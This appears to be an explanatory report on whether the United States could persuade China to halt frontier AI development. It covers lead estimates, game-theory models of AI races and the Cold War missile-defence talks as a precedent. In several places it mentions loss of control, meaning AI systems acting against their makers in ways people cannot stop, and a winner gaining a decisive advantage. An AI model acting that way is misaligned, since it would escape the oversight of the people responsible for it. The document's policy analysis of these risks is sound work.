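# How One Country's AI Project Could Persuade Rival States to Halt Their Own

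## What would it mean to persuade a rival state to halt AI development?

A state that leads the world in artificial intelligence (AI) may conclude that the technology is too dangerous to develop further for now. If it stops alone while a rival is only months or a few years behind, the rival will catch up, continue, and create the same danger somewhat later. To prevent this, the leader has to get the rival to stop too. At the end of 2026, the leader is the United States and its most important rival is China.

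The AI at issue is frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time. Companies build it with better methods, better data and, above all, more compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that several American developers openly aim to build systems that outperform humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence would be more capable still, far outperforming the best humans at nearly all mental work. Most people who want a halt worry chiefly about loss of control, in which AI systems act against their makers' intentions in ways that people cannot stop. Others would support a halt because they fear misuse, mass unemployment or war.

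A halt stops the development of more capable AI, for a fixed or open-ended period, but people may keep using existing systems. A slowdown, or pacing, only limits how fast capabilities grow, for instance by capping the compute that companies may use or restricting the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count longer safety testing before release as pacing, since companies would keep building in the meantime. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that stops launching products but keeps training stronger models has not halted.

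The American government has not concluded that AI development should stop. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX endorsed it. President Trump dismissed such calls, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Amodei also put a limit on the slowdown. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. On this view, any pause longer than America's lead needs China's consent.

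### How far ahead the United States is

Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, according to an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. In its data, which run to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Later measurements mostly agree. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. In hacking and cyber defence, where governments worry most, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best model that anyone may download.

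Other figures make the race look much closer. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, tied one of OpenAI's best models on a public ranking of text models when it was released in July 2026 (Axios, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). Caixin Global (2026) cited a Stanford University report that put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record.

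A small gap in score can mean a lag of many months. On Epoch AI's index, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max of September 2025 scored about 145 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro of that November about 154, a difference of roughly 6 percent. But OpenAI's o3 had already scored 147 in April, so the Chinese model was about level with an American model five months older. For a halt, the gap is better measured in months, because what matters is how soon the follower would reach the point where the leader stopped. Public rankings can also overstate a model's abilities. In the month Kimi K3 launched, British and American government testers found it well below the frontier on cyber tasks (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

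The gap between American and Chinese models now seems to be widening. In late November the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put it at up to nine months, after Washington tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese firms abroad and American laboratories made their models harder to copy. On one index the best public American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, although a recent change to the index's method had set Chinese models back somewhat.

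American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, and on past trends that alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. ChinaTalk attributes the shorter actual lead to "drafting", in which Chinese laboratories train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), buy the same training data later at lower prices, and adopt methods that others have already proved. Without this help, they would be 13 to 14 months behind. The true lead may also be a couple of months longer than the lead measured from released models, because American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months.

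As of December 2026, China's public models trail American ones by roughly six to nine months, which leaves very little time. Early in the year, Anthropic built Claude Mythos, the first model to raise serious national security concerns. In *China's AI runs on American chips*, 80,000 Hours expects China to have an equivalent within months. If a capability frightens the leading country into stopping, its rival will probably have the same capability within a year.

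### Why a private laboratory looks like an arm of the state

Companies rather than governments build the leading AI models in both the United States and China. The American models come from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Chinese ones come from technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance) and a few start-ups, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot. The Chinese state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and expects the companies to turn breakthroughs into products at scale, according to Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*.

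Washington's ties to its companies are looser and more quarrelsome. In July 2026, during a feud over limits Anthropic wanted to place on military use, the US Air Force ordered its contractors to remove the company's products from weapons software by September. Within a month, contractors heard that they could disregard the order for now. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency kept using Anthropic's Mythos to find weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems and to test whether the model could break into well-protected foreign networks, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026).

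Chinese officials have more reason to notice the foreign networks in this, though an American reader may see a company standing up to its government. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported that the officials privately fear Mythos could become an offensive cyber weapon. In a September essay, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, cited technology from Anthropic and OpenAI as evidence that "certain nations and organizations" can now find software flaws at scale and carry out complex hacking, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). When Amodei called for a slowdown, the state-backed newspaper *Global Times* treated his call as an attempt to preserve Washington's dominance, although Trump had rejected a slowdown.

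The habit of treating a rival country's AI companies as extensions of its government is about a decade old. After AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the Chinese military held high-level seminars about it, according to Lawfare. Research cited by Patell and Guest found that Chinese military researchers treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. Patell and Guest think this belief would matter even if it were wrong, and it is partly right. The Pentagon has given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards of up to $200 million, and the government could draw closer to the companies later. Americans reason the same way about China. Amodei's essay, for example, refers to projects "associated" with the Chinese Communist Party, not to Alibaba or DeepSeek.

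Beijing would hold the American government responsible for whatever American laboratories did. An American offer to halt would therefore be worth little if the president made it but left the companies free to continue, or if the companies made it without the government.

### Accept, agree or coerce

Suppose a state has strong evidence that a rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and it fears the consequences. Some writers on AI governance call this the rival AI deployment problem. The state can accept the deployment, agree on terms with the rival beforehand, or try to stop the rival by force or pressure.

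Great powers seldom accept a rival's advance when they think their security is at stake, but it has happened. Britain let the United States overtake it without a war, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from getting nuclear weapons. Acceptance avoids a conflict, but it lets the rival decide alone how much safety is enough and what the AI is used for.

Coercion ranges from sanctions to sabotage to military strikes. Other states imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme, and the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked centrifuges there. Israel bombed what it believed was a nuclear site in Syria. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect capable states to threaten sabotage against any AI project that looks like an imminent danger to their survival. Such measures more often delay a determined and powerful rival than stop it, and they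 could escalate between nuclear powers.

An agreement made before deployment might delay AI until its developers can show that it does what they intend, and might also settle what states may use it for. Rivals could probably accept medical research or clean energy, but would find it much harder to accept research that might produce new weapons. Deployment here includes starting a training run that is likely to produce advanced AI, so the agreement could take the form of a halt. Its weakness is that each side needs good reason to believe the other is keeping its word.

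This list of choices assumes that advanced AI arrives suddenly, as a single system; that states, not companies or universities, are the main players; that some states will feel threatened by a rival's AI; and that they know how far the rival's project has got. Chen's essay suggests that some states now feel threatened. The other three assumptions fit 2026 less well. Capabilities have risen in steps, from one model to the next, and companies do most of the development. Outsiders cannot test the models that laboratories keep to themselves, and intelligence services have made large mistakes before. The Soviet atomic bomb came sooner than the United States expected, and the West failed to discover the Soviet biological weapons programme of the 1970s and 1980s. States still have the same three choices, but they will probably face them repeatedly and with poor information.

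China has to decide how to respond to American AI, and an American government that wanted to stop would have to decide how to respond to Chinese AI that might overtake America's. Persuasion matters because agreement is the only one of the three responses that could halt development on both sides without a fight.

### What a rival has to believe before it stops

A state that stops by choice, without being forced, needs to hold three beliefs.

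A rival state must believe that the danger is real and that its own AI is part of that danger. Chen's warning does not meet this condition, because if the danger is American AI in hostile hands, the natural response is to build better AI at home. Loss of control is different because it threatens the people who build the system along with everyone else. The idea is not new to Beijing. Chinese standards bodies have acknowledged that AI may go beyond human control, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* noted. However, acknowledging the possibility in a policy document is a much smaller step than giving up a national priority because of it.

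To halt, a rival state must also believe that the others will stop. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his own skill within a year, wrote in a widely read blog post that other companies' models would develop even if he slacked off, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Liu was writing about his career, not national security, but a minister could reason the same way. A state can be thoroughly frightened of AI and still race if it expects its rivals to.

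Finally, the rival must believe that stopping will not leave it worse off than racing. This is hardest for a state that is behind, since a halt today would keep China six to nine months behind. Liu trusted neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to share the most advanced AI cheaply with everyone, and especially did not want Anthropic to control it. Amodei's proposal paired a slowdown with continued limits on chip sales to China, which Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told WYSO raises an obvious question for Beijing about what cooperation would involve.

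The gravest version of this worry is that a rival gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it can impose its will on all other states and keep doing so. Patell and Guest doubt that AI could provide one, because the holder would have to reduce the harm from a retaliatory attack to a level it could bear. The political scientist James Fearon reaches a similar view in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He argues that nobody could test a disarming strike on a nuclear power in advance, and that the defender could answer with decoys and other ways of delivering its weapons. But Karl Mueller, in the same volume, points out that leaders act on what they believe a rival can do, whether or not they are right. A halt that holds is attractive to a follower with this fear because it keeps the leader from gaining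 such an advantage, but a halt that the leader secretly breaks, or is the first to end, could be the follower's worst outcome.

None of these beliefs can substitute for another. A government that doubts the danger will see a rival's halt as a chance to overtake. One that accepts the danger but expects its rivals to cheat will continue development, and one that trusts its rivals to stop may still refuse terms that keep it in second place. The leading state must also hold all three beliefs, or it will not make the offer. The following sections cover how a state could produce each belief in a rival, and how far anyone has succeeded.

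## Why do states keep racing when they see the danger?

Fear of AI may not stop a state that expects its rivals to race. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows when fear alone is enough to end a race.

### A worked example

In a simple model, two states that are equally good at building AI each decide whether to race or halt without knowing the other's choice. Winning the race is worth 100 to a state and losing it is worth 0. If both halt, each gets 60, since neither dominates the other and both keep the AI they already have. A catastrophe such as loss of control is worth −100 to both, whichever state caused it. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

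The chance of a catastrophe is q if only one state races and a higher chance, p, if both do, because states take more risks under pressure from a rival.

A state that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, so its average result is 100 × (1 − q) − 100 × q, or 100 − 200q. The state that halted gets 0 if the racer wins and −100 if there is a catastrophe, so its average is −100q. When both race, each has an even chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, so each averages 50 × (1 − p) − 100 × p, or 50 − 150p. The table gives one state's average result at three levels of danger.

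| Illustrative results for one state | Low danger (q = 0.1, p = 0.2) | Middle danger (q = 0.3, p = 0.4) | High danger (q = 0.5, p = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| It races, the other halts | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| It halts, the other races | −10 | −30 | −50 |
| Both race | 20 | −10 | −55 |

When the danger is low, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. A state that races gets 80 instead of 60 if its rival halts, and 20 instead of −10 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 20 each, although each would get 60 if both halted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects, questioned separately, who each do better by betraying the other. A promise to halt does little to change this, because each state would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

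At the middle level, each state wants to do what the other does. If the rival halts, a state gets 60 from halting and 40 from racing. If the rival races, it gets −30 from halting and −10 from racing. This is an assurance game, sometimes called a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. Both halting and both racing are equilibria, meaning that neither state would want to change course on its own. The two states can get stuck racing even though each would halt if it could count on the other to do the same.

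When the danger is high, halting is a state's better choice whatever its rival does. A state that halts alone still does terribly, scoring −50, but joining the race would make a catastrophe so much more likely that its score would fall to −55. In this case, a government that understands the danger will halt without any promise from its rival.

In the assurance game, a state will halt only if it sees at least a 50% chance that its rival will halt too. If r is the chance that the rival halts, the expected payoff is 60r − 30(1 − r), or 90r − 30, for halting and 40r − 10(1 − r), or 50r − 10, for racing. These are equal when r is 0.5. At 40%, racing is better by 10 to 6, and at 60%, halting is better by 24 to 20.

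The greater the danger, the less sure a state needs to be that its rival will cooperate, although some trust is always necessary within the assurance game. If q is 0.21 and p is 0.31, just past the point where the prisoner's dilemma ends, a state needs to be about 92% sure. If q is 0.4 and p is 0.5, it needs to be only about 27% sure.

The two states also have to share the fear, because the less worried government can determine what both do. Suppose one government believes the low numbers and the other believes the middle ones. The less worried government will race regardless. The more worried one knows this, so it races too, because racing gives it −10 and holding back alone gives it −30.

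### How dangerous must AI be before a halt can hold?

Several published models distinguish between the two games, but they differ on what falls under each. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) has the simplest model. Two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives up some precautions. The country that arrives first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both payoffs are reduced by c to reflect the added danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates still has a probability x of arriving first, where x is less than one half.

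Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, and winning is worth A − B more than losing, so the temptation to accelerate is (0.5 − x) × (A − B). If the temptation is larger than the shared cost, c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is smaller, they are in an assurance game. With a prize of 100 for the winner, nothing for the loser and an x of 0.2, the shared cost has to exceed 30 before restraint can hold. Narrowing the gap between winning and losing lowers this threshold. However, Abraham and colleagues assume that one of the two countries will certainly build AGI, so their careful option is closer to a slowdown than to a halt.

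A 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, includes a halt and gives it a value of zero for both sides. A state whose rival has halted should then halt too if the chance of catastrophe exceeds W / (W + D), where W is the benefit of winning and D is the harm of a catastrophe. If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and both Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have publicly given probabilities of 10% or more. The formula leaves out the harm of losing, because a state whose rival has halted cannot lose. But the worse it would be to lose, the surer a state must be that its rival has really stopped.

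The weak point in this calculation is the ratio of D to W. A reader of the essay objected that a leader might expect superintelligence to cure ageing, so winning quickly could let them live almost indefinitely. The essay's author replied that government leaders, at least, do not seem to think about AI this way. If they did, they might not stop until the chance of catastrophe was well above 10%.

The temptation to cheat also depends on how close AGI seems. In an ordinary arms race, a state that cheats this year may face retaliation next year, and the prospect of dealing with each other for many more years can deter both sides from cheating. AGI might remove that deterrent, since a rival that has just lost decisively may be unable to retaliate. Abraham and colleagues model this as a series of rounds, in each of which AGI may or may not arrive. Where the prize is large enough to tempt a country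 to cheat, cooperation is easier to sustain if AGI still looks distant and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. The temptation grows as the expected date approaches. Governments that wait for stronger evidence of danger may therefore find it harder to agree to stop, because the prize may also look close by the time the evidence arrives.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* presents another set of models. The first has a single round, in which cooperation would bring the most growth but both sides sabotage each other. Adding repeated rounds, first strikes and powerful new weapons makes the outcome worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both states.

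### Why more danger may not stop the race

A state that sees the danger may still race because it thinks holding back is even more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, imagine an American government that is about to build superintelligence and is 90% confident of controlling it. The government thinks there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead if America holds back, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control. Building carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and holding back a 20% chance, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

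Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on a state's decision to go first. In Tan's model, a leader deploys AGI and a follower does not. V is the value of AGI, π is the chance that it does what its makers intend, D is the harm a catastrophe does to each side, and I is the leader's investment. If the leader captures all of AGI's value, its expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is −(1 − π)D. The expected harm is the same for both, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following, and leading is better whenever πV exceeds I.

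Suppose the investment is 10, the chance of success is 50% and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100. A state will want to deploy before its rival as soon as AGI is worth 20. But even for the winner, deployment isn't worth the risk until AGI is worth 120. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because states in it rush to do something they expect to harm them. If the loss from a catastrophe is 200 instead, the top of the range rises to 220 and the bottom stays at 20. A greater danger therefore makes the region larger without making states more hesitant. According to the Lowy Institute's plain-language version of the argument, Washington and Beijing are already in this region.

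A state has more reason to race if it believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 60%, and a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100. Going first is then worth an extra 20 to it, which Tan calls the saviour premium. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, though at least one of them must be wrong. The premium grows with the size of the feared catastrophe, so the people who worry most may race hardest. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

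Tan's result assumes that if a state doesn't deploy first, its rival will, which rules out the outcome where neither deploys. If AGI is worth 60 in the example above, the leader can expect −30 and the follower −50, so a state that is sure its rival will deploy should deploy first. But if both could hold off, each would get 0, which is better than winning. Throughout the suicide region, both states would prefer a halt that held to victory, so including that option makes the race an assurance game.

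Tan writes that Abraham and colleagues describe states that have not yet started racing, whereas his own model begins with the race under way and each side assuming the other will accelerate. He therefore expects voluntary pauses to fail, and he also doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow anyone down. This seems too pessimistic as a general rule. A disaster could change what each government expects the other to do, and in an assurance game that is enough to change the outcome, even though the disaster would not change how leading compares with following.

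Tan also assumes, as do Abraham and colleagues, that once one state is racing, a second racer adds nothing to the danger. That removes the high-danger case, in which a state halts whatever its rival does. In the worked example, if p were equal to q, a state facing a racer would always do better by racing too. Whether a frightened state would ever stop alone therefore depends on how much its own project adds to the risk. A government has little reason to stay out of the race if it thinks its rival will doom the world anyway by continuing.

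### What racers do with knowledge of each other

States choose how carefully to race as well as whether to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how much a team minds another's success. At 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

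In this model, better information generally makes everyone less safe. Take two teams with full enmity and a μ of 2, meaning that differences in capability can be twice as large as anything a team could gain by dropping its precautions. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose complete safety and the risk of disaster is zero. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 33%. If both teams know both capabilities, it is 42%.

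A leader who sees a rival close behind will cut precautions to stay ahead, while one with a visibly large lead can be careful. Without information, no team can tell whether cutting corners would win it the race. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, making everything public is safer than letting each team know only its own capability. With enmity at 0.5 and μ, the importance of capability, at 0.5, the risk is 67% if everything is public and 78% if each team knows only its own capability. Complete ignorance is still safest, at 50%.

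Less enmity always lowers the risk. With full information and a μ of 2, halving the enmity cuts the risk from 42% to 23%. More competitors usually raise the risk. With full enmity and no information, going from two teams to five raises it from zero to 60%.

The United States and China are closer to the case where rivals know each other's progress than to the case where they don't, because outsiders measure the gap between their released models almost every month. Under this model of the race, we should expect a leader whose margin shrinks from a year to six months to become less careful, even if its government is just as worried as before.

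Rivals who want to halt should still share some information with each other. Armstrong and colleagues give their teams no option to stop, and they acknowledge that secrecy can hinder the trust that an agreement needs. In an assurance game, a state has to know that its rival is holding back. Checking this without revealing too much is difficult, because evidence of restraint may also reveal strength. Tan sees the same problem in monitoring. A leader can take its time if it has proof that its rival is years from AGI, but proof that the leader is nearly there could push the follower to rush out an unsafe system.

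### Is racing the sensible choice?

The case for racing starts from the claim that AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, thinks a safety treaty is fanciful. He argues that any government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that a few months' delay could leave it behind for good. Each side would then be tempted to break out of the treaty, and would expect the other to be tempted too.

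Hunter Ash, whom the essay also quotes, adds that nuclear deterrence is a poor guide to the AI race. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and can fire back if a rival fires first. People who fear superintelligence think that building it is the same act as using it, so a state that kept a promise not to build it would have nothing to retaliate with if a rival did. Ash concludes that stopping makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%.

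States also have reasons to hurry that have nothing to do with their rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents these reasons before arguing against racing. Safe AGI could cure diseases and speed up economic growth, and a delay would make people wait longer for those benefits. Safety research may also depend on advanced models, both as objects of study and as researchers. If so, halting AI development would delay much of the safety work meant to make a halt unnecessary.

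The argument from safety research is partly right, but it gives little guidance on how fast to go. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Much of their work is testing models for dangerous abilities, and, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, such a test is of little use to a developer that cannot risk stopping when the result is bad. Some remedies are political, such as laws or an understanding between Washington and Beijing, and better models will not bring those about much sooner.

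To test the strategic argument, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with payoffs that an advocate of racing might accept: a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1, because haste adds to the danger of war, misuse and loss of control. They lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, because a winner may need a very large lead to dominate anyone, and rivals can narrow a lead by stealing or copying models.

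On these revised numbers, racing is never worse than holding back, but it is no longer always better. A state gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, but if the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A state with even slight doubt about its rival would therefore still race, so the argument for restraint needs further support. The two philosophers suggest that cooperation would bring its own benefits, raising the value of joint restraint above 3, and that human extinction may be far worse than a rival's victory.

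Katzke and Futerman instead dispute that the prize is worth racing for. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage and that states put survival first, but they point to three dangers. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack the project before it was finished. An AI strong enough to defeat a great power would also threaten its makers' survival if they lost control of it. And whoever controlled it would have the same advantage over their own countrymen as over foreigners, so an American victory might end American democracy. More recently, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also warns that an all-out race would seriously endanger the United States itself.

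Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Their imaginary American government had to be more than 90% sure that its rival would hold back. The difference comes mostly from the value assigned to winning. Someone who thinks winning would probably be worth little needs little trust in the other side, while someone who expects to control the AI and trusts American institutions with it needs a great deal. Much of the disagreement about racing is about how good winning would be, which game theory cannot settle.

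Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, makes a different case for speed in her volume with colleagues. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when states know that something powerful is coming but cannot judge how far their rivals have got or what they intend. Between 1945 and 1962, similar uncertainty helped bring the United States and the Soviet Union into repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Getting through this period faster would leave less time for a fatal misreading. Once AGI existed, governments could also use it to forecast how a blockade or sanctions might escalate, and rivals who shared such forecasts would be less likely to misunderstand each other.

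Kreps's argument is about war between states that misjudge each other, and it does not address an AI that its makers cannot control. She also assumes that governments can see a fair amount of each other's progress through published test results and the amount of compute in use, but a race gives companies and governments reasons to hide this information. Finally, she assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, the murky period will be short anyway, and there is less to gain from hurrying through it.

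In the same volume, Miles Brundage argues that speed is the danger. The published policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did so. By 2025, outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks with a new model before its release, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage accepts that better procedures explain part of the change. But he argues that if they explained all of it, companies would have been fixing more known faults before release, and they were not. *Racing to the Precipice* predicts this behaviour from close rivals who can see each other.

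Kreps is still right that if two states announced a halt but neither could see what the other was doing, they would prolong the uncertainty she fears, perhaps for years. Each would have reason to take an unexplained data centre or a laboratory's sudden silence as a sign that the other had started again.

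## What could convince a rival government that the danger is real?

When two states are each deciding whether to race, the one that fears the danger less can determine whether both race. An American government that wanted a halt would therefore have to raise Beijing's estimate of the danger. Telling Beijing about the danger is one of the least effective ways to do that, though it is the obvious one.

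### Why a rival discounts the warning

A country that leads in AI keeps its lead if it persuades its rival to stop. It would gain from warning of danger whether or not the danger was real, so the rival learns little from the warning.

Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30% chance that the next generation of AI could escape human control. They believe Washington would be 90% likely to warn them if the danger were real and 70% likely to do so if it were not, since the warning would suit Washington either way. A warning should then raise their estimate only to about 36%, which is 0.3 × 0.9 divided by (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7).

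Now suppose Chinese engineers test a Chinese model. The test has a 90% chance of giving an alarming result if the danger is real and a 10% chance if it isn't. An alarming result should raise the officials' estimate from 30% to 79%. The test gives far fewer false alarms than Washington does, though it is no better at detecting a real danger.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a general rule. The harder it would be for the other side to produce a piece of evidence if there were no danger, the more that evidence persuades a suspicious government. An American warning is even less persuasive when it comes with measures to keep China behind, as Amodei's September call for a slowdown did. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that Beijing is likely to weigh the competitive consequences of such a proposal as well as its safety benefits.

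### The argument over missile defence

In the 1960s the United States tried to persuade the Soviet Union that anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which fire interceptors at incoming nuclear missiles, would leave both countries worse off. Both were developing such systems. The Soviet Union paraded what appeared to be one in November 1964, and the American system was called Nike-X.

A defence can be dangerous if it leads a rival to build more weapons. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, argued that Moscow would respond to Nike-X, a proposed American missile defence, by adding just enough missiles to overwhelm it. According to a State Department history, he expected the United States to spend many more billions of dollars for no real gain. America's military chiefs disagreed because they thought saving some lives and protecting some of the country's forces would justify the cost.

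*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) explains a second objection that strategists had. Nuclear deterrence works because each side can still destroy the other after suffering an attack. If one side could shoot down most of the weapons its enemy had left after an attack, the enemy would have a strong reason to fire first in a crisis.

In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. Over lunch, at Johnson's request, McNamara proposed limits on both offensive and defensive nuclear weapons. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, Read's summary, reports that Kosygin said offensive weapons, not defences, were the root of the tension. He asked what mankind could gain if the two countries gave up defences but continued the rest of the arms race, and would agree only to consider offence and defence together.

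McNamara repeated that he was proposing limits on both offensive and defensive weapons, but Kosygin went back to a recent speech in which McNamara had said that offensive weapons were cheaper. Kosygin said the speech had shocked him and accused the Americans of taking a "commercial approach". Two days later Johnson asked repeatedly when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin answered that the two governments should first discuss Vietnam and the Middle East. A photo caption in the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021), a collection of declassified documents, describes Kosygin as "bemused" by McNamara's talk.

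That August an American diplomat in Moscow asked Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to Washington, what had gone wrong. In a letter published by the National Security Archive, the diplomat recalled assuring Dobrynin that the United States was not trying to "freeze an advantage". Dobrynin thought Johnson had made a mistake in having McNamara speak before so many people, and said McNamara had been much more convincing in private. He added that it was hard for a diplomat to debate the subject, because opponents of an agreement, whom the American took to be the Soviet military, could raise technical arguments that a diplomat couldn't dispute.

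Soviet scientists could answer those arguments. American scientists had been making the case against missile defence to them since at least 1964 at the Pugwash conferences, where researchers from both blocs met unofficially. *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989) reports that the Americans argued that year that missile defences would fail against a determined adversary and set off a race between offence and defence. They proposed a treaty to limit the systems.

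In December 1967 seven Americans, including Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, spent three days in Moscow with a Soviet group led by the academician Mikhail Millionshchikov. The American record, in the National Security Archive's *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, shows that Paul Doty, a chemist who led the American group, wanted the two sides to agree on what was driving the arms race before they discussed any remedy. He described mutual deterrence as an "unpleasant code by which to live", but one that had worked. He thought each side made cautious guesses about the other's weapons and then overreacted to those guesses.

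Aleksandr Shchukin, one of the Soviet scientists, asked whether the Americans were saying that missile defences had led to missiles with multiple warheads. George Rathjens, one of the Americans, said yes. He said the United States was fitting its missiles with multiple warheads in response to missile defences, and was perhaps overreacting. This was much stronger evidence than a forecast, because McNamara's prediction had already come true in America's own weapons programme and Rathjens admitted it even though it could hurt his country's image.

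The Soviets had influenced the Americans too. Khvostov, another Soviet participant, remarked that it was new to hear the Americans discuss offence and defence together, as Kosygin had asked at Glassboro, and Millionshchikov called this a definite advance. The Vietnam War remained an obstacle, and Millionshchikov could not imagine an arms agreement while the war threatened to bring the two countries into a military confrontation.

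Physics Today's *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms Control Advisers* describes a letter in which Soviet scientists later recalled that American physicists had helped convince senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defence was futile, because fairly simple countermeasures could defeat it, and counterproductive, because it would provoke an arms race. Soviet physicists could check the claim about countermeasures without trusting any American.

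The two governments signed the ABM Treaty in 1972, five years after Glassboro. It limited each side to two defended areas and restricted testing and radars. A second agreement that year put temporary limits on offensive missiles, which partly met Kosygin's demand. The American government had also changed its position. In 1969 President Richard Nixon and Kissinger, by then his national security adviser, had wanted a limited defence to protect missile sites and stop small or accidental attacks, according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in June 2002, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks.

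### Did the argument work, or did Moscow follow its interests?

*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) gives much of the credit for nuclear arms control to an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about how something works and whose knowledge governments recognise. American strategists and scientists developed the theory of arms control, the American government adopted it as the basis for negotiations, and it then spread to the Soviet Union. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so leaders had to rely on the experts' models. Governments deciding about superintelligence are in a similar position.

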